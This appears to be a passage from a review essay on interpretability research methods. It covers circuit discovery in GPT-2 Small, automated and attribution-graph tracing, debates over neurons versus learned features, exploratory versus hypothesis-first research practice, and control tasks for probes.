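| Name mover | "to" → "Mary" | Copy the name into the prediction | Direct path to the logits: the lead of "Mary" falls |
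| Negative name mover | "to" → "Mary" | Lower the score of the name | Direct path to the logits: the lead rises |
| S-inhibition | "to" → second "John" | Turn name movers away from "John" | Path to the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | second "John" → first "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| Induction | second "John" → "went" | Give the same signal by another route | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
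| Previous token | "went" → first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before | Path to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Take over if the name movers fail | Direct path to the logits, with the name movers switched off |

The researchers found the last class of heads by accident. They switched off all three name movers to check whether they had missed anything, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

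One experiment came close to an interchange intervention. The S-inhibition heads might steer attention away from the word "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues built sentences that changed only one of these signals at a time and found that both signals mattered, but position mattered more. They then traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The researchers chose a specific variable and swapped in another value of it, but they reported a change in score rather than the share of swaps that gave a predicted answer.

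They summarised the circuit as an algorithm with three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. They never turned these steps into a causal model. They also left parts of the account unchecked for lack of time, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads copy information about position.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by switching off every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over the three-name sentences, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is who. (Setting activations to zero gave noisier results.) Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference with only the circuit *C* running, and *F*(*M*) the average for the full model. They measured faithfulness by the gap between them:

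|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

The circuit alone therefore reached 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87%.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two separate copies of a mechanism and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, a researcher can delete that copy from both the circuit and the network, since the network will carry on with the other. Wang and colleagues called this requirement completeness. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the gap

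|*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

should be small. Even if *K* could include only whole heads, 26 heads would give about 67 million sets, so the researchers sampled. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes. But when they built up *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole behaviour. The sets that did this mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

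The third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to matter under some conditions. Each part changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other parts. The effect is small for some heads, but the test rules out parts with no role.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, matched the network better than the full circuit despite being less complete, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Random deletions showed that it was incomplete much more easily than they did for the full circuit, but the search for the worst set produced similarly large gaps in both. The 87% covers only the attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the blocks of neurons intact in these tests. When they switched off all the blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

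The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model picks the name that is not repeated, a second mention of "Mary" should make errors more likely. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

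### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Nanda reports that later researchers found the same self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The negative name movers also turned out to have a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, one of these heads, the eighth in GPT-2 Small's eleventh layer, suppresses that prediction. This explains some of the self-repair, because the head has nothing to suppress once the name movers are off. But this account is also incomplete, since only about 77% of the head's effect remained when researchers removed everything it does except this suppression.

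By 2024 this style of research had become somewhat less popular. Researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that it could work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the process was slow and laborious. Nanda saw little value in more manual studies of small models.

Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. The task is less useful for testing whether an AI agent can discover a circuit, because current models' training data includes descriptions of this one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads and refers to the published results, although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

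### Automating the search

Path patching requires many repetitive experiments, which a program can run. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the measure of success and the units. ACDC then treats the network as a graph of components and connections. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, and at each component it patches the incoming connections one at a time with activations from a source prompt. After each patch it measures how far the output has moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

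*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ_t *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*))

*P*(*t*) is the probability that the full network gives to token *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability after the patches. If patching a connection raises *D* by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

Conmy and colleagues claim that ACDC recovers most of a circuit, judged against circuits that people had found by hand, so any mistakes in those earlier circuits affect the comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, goes further and credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including the one for indirect objects. ACDC also returns a graph without explaining what the components compute, so a researcher who stops there has no high-level model.

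Attribution patching, which Nanda developed mostly at Anthropic, is much cheaper. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score *m* changes as an activation *a* changes:

effect ≈ (*a*_source − *a*_base) · ∇*m*(*a*_base)

Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads separately takes 144 runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component at once with two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate assumes the score changes linearly, which can be badly wrong. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query does almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query entirely might move the attention elsewhere. Google DeepMind researchers later corrected for this case, and others used gradient estimates to speed up the search that ACDC performs.

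### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and blocks of neurons do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can only be a coarse description. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses much smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons in a language model. Its units are learned features, most of which are inactive at any one time. If *x*_k is the running sum at layer *k*, the features *a*_k at that layer and the imitated output *ŷ*_l of the neurons at layer *l* are

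*a*_k = *f*(*E*_k *x*_k)

*ŷ*_l = Σ_{k≤l} *D*_{k→l} *a*_k

The matrices *E* and *D* are learned, and *f* sets weak values to zero. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Training penalises imitation errors and the use of too many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

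Ameisen and colleagues substitute the features for the neurons and call the result a replacement model. On a smaller 18-layer network, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the replacement model differs from the original, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. These changes guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

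With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The error terms appear as nodes that affect others but have no explanation. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

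In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly supplies "Austin". The model might have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path.

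They then tested this on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Next they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This resembles a successful interchange intervention on a variable for the state, but it comes from a single prompt, with no accuracy figure over many swaps.

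The graphs can also contradict what researchers expect. When Claude wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line, and altering them there changed the final word. Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected Claude to choose the rhyme at the last word, found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

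### How much the checks establish

Anthropic's researchers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. They fix their feature labels and groups before they see the results of the interventions, so they can't redefine a feature to fit an awkward result. But other choices remain open. They usually alter whole groups of features at once, push them to the opposite of their normal values, and report the layer range where the effect is largest. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some effects on intermediate features are bound to agree with the graph because of how the intervention works, and they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

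Researchers can also easily read too much into a single success. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was what 9 + 9 would give, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91.

Their broader tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real network. When they altered both the replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each layer, so the graph predicts nearby effects much better than distant ones.

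Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. The most obvious gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The 2021 work on induction heads had already explained that step. Four months after Lindsey and colleagues' paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In other failures, error terms dominate the graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what led Claude to refuse.

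Outside researchers can now check such work on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds the graphs for models with up to 14 billion weights. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

### Neurons or learned features

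Using learned features introduces the transcoder's errors, which researchers accepted because neurons had seemed unreadable. In 2023 Anthropic called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues still found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and produced simpler graphs.

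Several groups have since challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Cammarata went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that first served as an example of superposition, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

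A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), quantified the claim in a related Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

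In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggested why single neurons had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap also asked what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

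Readable neurons would remove the need for a replacement model and its error terms, but circuits could still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

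## Why do circuits guides tell researchers to explore before forming a hypothesis?

In causal abstraction, researchers write down a hypothesis before running the first swap, whereas circuits researchers usually write theirs last. The best-known circuits guides defend this order on the grounds that nobody yet knows which hypotheses about neural networks are worth testing, and that a researcher who starts with one will therefore probably miss what the network is doing.

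The argument dates from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the article that opened the Circuits series. *Zoom In* compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, whose members disagree about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, as in the rest of machine learning, while others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about it. They wrote that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change.

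### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn published a fuller defence of exploration, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, in March 2024. They point out that researchers in a mature field can often list the serious candidate explanations. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against one particular rival, because physicists have good reason to think that the truth is among the few theories they are comparing. A single well-chosen number may then be enough to decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and would not have found the answer by comparing the sources on the list.

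Nanda gives similar advice in terms of probability in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025). While exploring, a researcher should keep most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". An invented example shows what difference this makes. Suppose a researcher gives hypothesis *H*₁ a probability of 20%, its rival *H*₂ 10%, and all the explanations not yet thought of 70%. An experiment then produces a result that had a 50% chance under *H*₁, 5% under *H*₂ and, at a guess, 25% under the rest. By Bayes' rule,

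P(*H*₁ | result) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

*H*₁ is now 20 times as probable as the other named hypothesis, but it is still more likely to be false than true. A researcher who had considered only those two hypotheses would give *H*₁ a probability of about 95%.

Interchange interventions have the same limit, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged in their study of Alpaca. Researchers can use them only to compare hypotheses that someone has written down.

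Nanda recounts a real example from the board game Othello in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on random legal games, then trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes failed to find which squares held black or white pieces, but more complex probes succeeded, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Nanda later found that linear probes worked if they looked for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, and no fixed direction tracks "black". With the right variable, Nanda could also change the model's moves by simple vector arithmetic.

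Running the original linear probes on more Othello games would only have reinforced the wrong conclusion. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda cites a write-up of the Othello work as an example of exploration.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Olah and Jermyn also distrust summary statistics, the single numbers researchers use to summarise large amounts of data. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look different on a graph. One is a scattered line, another is a smooth curve, and the other two each contain a stray point that distorts the statistics. Researchers in established fields have learned the weaknesses of their usual statistics, but interpretability researchers have not yet had time to do so.

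Olah and Jermyn say that some papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to a property of interest, and then measure it carefully. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, after Richard Feynman's essay on research that only looks rigorous. Error bars on such a metric show how precisely researchers measured it, but not whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn think the habit persists partly because it is easy to defend. A line plot looks like science in any field, whereas showing a network's internals in detail often requires custom interactive displays.

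Their example of being led astray is their own. Jermyn and three colleagues were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as combinations of learned features. To keep most features inactive, researchers commonly add an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's activation *x*. Unfortunately, this also makes the active features weaker than they should be. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team reported trying a different penalty:

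penalty(*x*) = (*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*)

Its slope is *A*(1 − tanh²(*Bx*)). Near zero the slope is about *A*, the same as for an L1 penalty of that strength, so training still pushes weak activations to zero. At *Bx* = 3 the slope is about 1% of *A*, so strong activations hardly shrink.

The team compared the two kinds of SAE on two standard measures: the average number of features active at once, and how much of its performance the language model keeps when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. The new SAEs offered a better trade-off, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that fired too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time.

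An average can hide this. If 10,000 features each fire on 1% of tokens, an average of 100 are active on each token. The average is also about 100 if 500 features each fire on 15% of tokens and the other 9,500 each fire on 0.26%. The team varied both constants in the penalty and tried several changes to the SAE's design, but could not fix the problem and shelved the idea.

The episode is good evidence for inspecting features, but weaker evidence against using metrics. Both measures were accurate, but neither measured interpretability. Inspection revealed that something was wrong, but the researchers found the cause with another metric, the share of inputs on which each feature fires. Olah and Jermyn expect quantitative metrics to grow out of qualitative work in this way, and ask only that researchers distrust them at first. By August 2024 Anthropic was publishing evaluations of how interpretable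 SAE features are. In a study of how SAE training scales, Anthropic still recommended inspecting features by eye, because the quantity that training minimises is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are.

### The signal of structure

A researcher who distrusts the available numbers needs another way to tell a discovery from noise. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex and detailed to have come from chance, the instrument or anything else except the object under study. They describe it as an informal version of statistical significance that doesn't require the researcher to predict the pattern beforehand.

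The guides' historical example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells. According to *Zoom In*, microscopes had existed for about fifty years without much effect on science until Hooke published what he saw through them. A flawed lens can blur or distort an image, but it couldn't have produced the orderly rows of compartments he drew.

Olah and Jermyn's example from neural networks is a set of weights in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve detectors the Circuits articles described. These neurons receive input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. *Zoom In* shows that the weights between two detectors with the same orientation are positive along a curve and slightly negative or zero around it. Detectors with opposite orientations inhibit each other along the same curve. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detectors. Olah and Jermyn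 say that random noise would not produce this pattern, although people can argue about what it means.

Some saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to matter to a network's decision, look just as impressive but fail the test. They may show a crisp outline of a dog, but the outline comes mostly from the photograph. Structure in a saliency map can come from the network or its input, so a researcher must rule out the input before attributing the structure to the network. The curve detectors avoid this problem because researchers can read their weights without showing the network a picture. Most circuits work on language models relies on activations that the network computes for particular texts, so it doesn't avoid the problem. If a feature appears to follow the grammar of a sentence, some of that structure may come from the sentence rather than the network.

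Olah and Jermyn argue that a strong enough signal survives cherry-picking. Hooke might have examined hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them, and the cells would still have been real. The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. If a pattern has a probability *p* of appearing by chance in any one place, and a researcher looks in *N* independent places, the probability of finding it at least once is

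1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.01 and *N* = 100, this chance is 63%, so one good example is weak evidence. With *p* at one in a trillion and *N* = 1,000, it is one in a billion. But nobody can calculate *p* for a striking picture, so the researcher has to judge whether chance could have produced it, and people often see patterns in noise.

Researchers can correctly judge that there is some structure to explain and still misinterpret it. The weights that Olah and Cammarata first took as an example of superposition were real, but Cammarata now thinks they misread them. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found a more extreme case when they applied standard neuroscience methods to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely. The analyses produced plausible patterns but did not show how the chip processes information.

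Olah and Jermyn warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and they want researchers to combine the signal of structure with other evidence wherever possible.

### What Nanda asks for after the search

Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025, advises researchers to start by trying to gain information. In Nanda's experience, newcomers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis. Nanda suggests that they instead run many quick experiments and look at the results in different ways, making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough. If they learn nothing for two hours, they should try another approach. During this stage, it is fine to study a single prompt in depth, or even to believe something false for a while, as long as the researcher keeps trying to refute it.

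Nanda is much stricter once a researcher has a definite hypothesis. The researcher then needs numbers as well as examples, and should choose any case studies at random, because people cherry-pick without noticing. Nanda makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once. A single poem is enough to show that Claude sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance, but not to show how often it does so.

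The researcher should also think of other explanations, including boring ones. Suppose that switching off the first block of neurons ruins a model's performance on a task. Before theorising about what the block contributes to that task, the researcher should check whether switching it off ruins performance on other tasks too. Nanda recommends asking whether a result was more likely under the favoured hypothesis than under its rivals, since a result that the hypothesis predicts may be just as likely if a rival is true.

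Baselines serve a similar purpose. A method for steering a model should beat changing the prompt before anyone calls it useful, and the researcher should put comparable effort into making the prompt work. Researchers should also test a complicated method with each part removed. Nanda's example is RMU, a technique for making a model forget unwanted knowledge, whose inventors said that it pushed activations in a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the push was so large that it broke the model.

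Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. This is an impression from reading and supervising papers, not a count. One of Nanda's most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that nobody tested a simple explanation that would account for its results. Nanda is especially wary of exciting results and thinks false results are more likely than true ones to be exciting.

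The case made in a paper has to be stronger than the one that persuaded its author, because a sceptical reader hasn't seen the months of small observations that convinced the researcher. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda recommends limiting a paper to one to three specific new claims, supported by rigorous empirical evidence.

### Formal tools on the 2024 reading list

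Nanda demands evidence but shows little interest in formal methods. In the 2024 reading list, Nanda picks out one "crucial idea" from the paper on distributed alignment search (DAS), which is to use gradient descent to find a subspace that has a causal effect when patched, and writes that the rest of the paper "isn't necessary". Nanda adds that a single direction is often enough and that the paper made little effort to keep its subspaces small.

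This summary leaves out the high-level model, which makes DAS a test of a hypothesis. A search for any causal effect in the adding network would accept a direction that carried *x*, *x* + *y* or the finished sum, but DAS looks for one whose effects match the variable the researcher specified. Nanda's matched pairs of prompts partly make up for this by narrowing down what the direction could carry, but they don't require researchers to write down how the model uses it.

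Nanda is more positive about causal scrubbing, which in 2024 was Nanda's favourite attempt to measure how good an explanation is. It tests an explanation by making every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is right. But Nanda found the full procedure, which repeatedly matches activations across different prompts, painful to implement, and thought that researchers could "basically get away with not doing it in practice". Nanda gives no evidence for this and marks it as tentative with a question mark.

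In the same list, Nanda describes the induction heads report as "way overboard on rigour" and the completeness tests of Wang and colleagues as not very interesting. These comments are advice to readers with limited time on what to skim, so they don't show that Nanda would accept a paper without such tests. Nanda also praises a study of how a small network learned modular addition as one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse engineering in the field. Another section of the list covers attractive papers in which other researchers later found subtle flaws, and Nanda recommends it as training in scepticism.

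A reader of the 2025 guide asked whether "mechanistic" work has to include a causal explanation. Nanda replied that using a model's internals and being rigorous are separate matters, and that causal interventions are "one powerful form of rigour". For Geiger and colleagues, agreement under intervention is what makes an explanation correct. Nanda treats such agreement as one kind of evidence among several, which fits the move to more practical goals that Nanda announced in December 2025.

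### Publishing unfinished work

Anthropic's interpretability team shares some results in regular updates before they meet the standard for a paper. The team has opened these updates, from at least the *Circuits Updates* of May 2023 to those of June 2026, by asking readers to treat the contents like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Some items are early versions of later papers, and others are minor points that the team doesn't expect to write up.

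Later corrections have justified the label. In early 2024 the team recommended several adjustments to SAE training, including "ghost grads", a trick for reviving features that had stopped firing. In the February update, the team disclosed a bug that had applied the trick to every feature at the start of training, and added that removing the bug made the results worse. A month later, Anthropic withdrew a list of its earlier recommendations because they no longer made a meaningful difference after other changes and bug fixes. Notes on the February page now direct readers to the correction.

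These updates also let researchers publish failures. The tanh penalty didn't work, so it might never have become a paper, and without the update other groups could have seen the same promising scores and repeated the mistake. But the convention relies on readers to remember the label when they pass a result on.

### Does exploration excuse cherry-picking?

Researchers can cherry-pick model components as well as examples. Suppose someone searches the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small for one that responds to negation, and finds a promising head. Showing its behaviour on randomly chosen sentences, as Nanda asks, prevents the researcher from displaying only the best sentences, but the researcher also chose the head. If no head responded to negation, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still pick out about seven by chance.

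Two of the safeguards in Nanda's guides help here. One is informal preregistration, in which the researcher tracks which results came before the claim and which came after. If the head also responds to negation in a new set of sentences, the original search can't explain that result. The other is better statistics. Nanda refers readers to Paul Bogdan, a psychologist who has studied which psychology findings replicate. Bogdan's *Statistical Suggestions for Mech Interp Research and Beyond* (2025) recommends looking for small p-values. In studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 26% of the significant p-values should lie between 0.01 and 0.05. When most of a paper's results fall in that range, its samples may have been too small or its authors may have selected what to report.

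Enforcing scepticism is harder, because the person who explored the network also decides which rival explanations to take seriously and when to stop looking. Nanda concedes that telling people to try harder to be sceptical is fairly ineffective, and suggests asking mentors, colleagues or a language model to look for flaws in the result. Researchers can publish a blog post without doing this or recording how many heads, layers or tasks they tried first. Lindsey and colleagues did report how often their method gave satisfying insight, which lets readers judge how selective the published examples are.

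Starting with a hypothesis would not remove the problem either. Wu and colleagues had explicit models of Alpaca, but they still had to search for the layers and positions that fitted best. Their tests on new prompts were convincing because the search had not used those prompts, and testing the negation head on new sentences would be convincing for the same reason. Researchers can search as informally as they like, provided that they then test what they found in this way. The circuits guides are informal only about the search, and if Nanda's estimate is anywhere near right, many published papers do not meet the guides' standard for testing.

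## What does academic advice ask a researcher to state and test?

Academic researchers have written few personal guides like Nanda's. Their advice comes mostly in lectures, software tutorials and position papers (articles that argue for a change in how a field works), and it covers testing a hypothesis much more than finding one. Some of it has been hard to find. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released recordings of three guest lectures at Stanford partly because some research directions had been public only in the "related work" sections of papers.

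Stanford first offered CS 221M, a full course on interpretability, in spring 2026, and more than 200 people applied. Geiger, who now works at Goodfire, was one of the instructors. The schedule listed guest lecturers from both communities, including Potts and Saphra as well as Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey.

A course that Northeastern University (2026) ran in the same term comes closest to a guide to the whole research process. In January, teams pitched a concept to study, and they began presenting plots the following week. Under the course schedule, they were to refine their hypotheses only in March, after running causal experiments, and then check their results on larger or more varied models and data. This order is similar to Nanda's, so "hypothesis first" describes causal abstraction better than it describes academic teaching as a whole.

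### The workflow in the tutorials

*A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* is part of the documentation for pyvene, a software library for intervening on networks. In it, Zhengxuan Wu, who led the Alpaca study, describes a three-step loop. The researcher guesses which neurons store a variable, then tests the guess with swaps over many pairs of inputs. If the guess does badly, the researcher uses the results to propose another.

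Potts describes much the same method in a screencast for another Stanford course, and suggests writing the hypothesis as a small computer program. Potts says that if swapping some part of the network never affects the output, that part plays no causal role. This inference is safe in the screencast's tiny adding network, but not in a network with a backup copy of the mechanism.

The pyvene documentation also includes Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that readers can run. It uses the equality task from the first DAS experiments, in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger first builds a network by hand whose first layer compares the objects in each pair separately. Swaps on this network give the predicted output every time, because Geiger designed it to follow the algorithm.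 Geiger then trains a second network until it answers almost every question correctly, and asks whether it also follows the algorithm, since its accuracy alone can't show this.

### Choosing which inputs to swap

Potts warns in the screencast that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is "extremely sensitive" to the choice of swaps, and advises researchers to check how many of the swaps should change the answer. A 2026 CS 221M lecture, *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*, gave three criteria for choosing swaps. The base and source inputs should have different values of the variable under test, the swap should change the predicted output, and swapping a different variable should not lead to the same predicted output.

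The lecture uses the equality task as its example. In the base input (1,1,2,3), the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (5,8,13,21), neither pair is equal. If the patched activation stores whether the first pair is equal, the answer should change to "true". If it stores whether the second pair is equal, the answer should stay "false".

This pair of inputs doesn't rule out the rival explanation that the activation stores only the final answer. The source's own answer is "true", so such an activation would also pass the test. A source such as (5,8,13,13) rules out that explanation but no longer rules out the other one.

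| What the patched activation stores | Answer with source (5,8,13,21) | Answer with source (5,8,13,13) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair is equal | True | True |
| Whether the second pair is equal | False | True |
| The finished answer | True | False |
| Nothing that later layers use | False | False |

In this task no single source can exclude both rivals, so a researcher needs swaps of both kinds.

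The lecture gives a neater example, in which the model predicts an indirect object. The base prompt begins "Alice and Bob went to the library", the source prompt begins "Bob and Alice", and both continue with "Bob gave a book to". The right answer to both is "Alice". Suppose the model stores a pointer to the place where the giver's name first appeared. In the source prompt, the pointer refers to the first name. Copying it into the base run, where the first name is Alice, should make the model treat Alice as the giver and answer "Bob". Copying an activation that held only the finished answer could not produce that result.

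### Control tasks for probes

Researchers prefer interventions in large part because probes could do well even on random embeddings. A random embedding still gives each word its own vector, so a flexible enough probe can memorise that "of" is a preposition without using anything the network has learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Nothing about grammar helps with the second task. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

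selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second can learn nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the second type did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

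Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Researchers have both used and criticized the idea. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, and reported that this did not require the careful tuning that selective probes do. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was the most selective by other measures but still scored 74% on a control task. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't help with random labels. The objection is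 fair because each label depends on which word is present, and activations usually carry that information.

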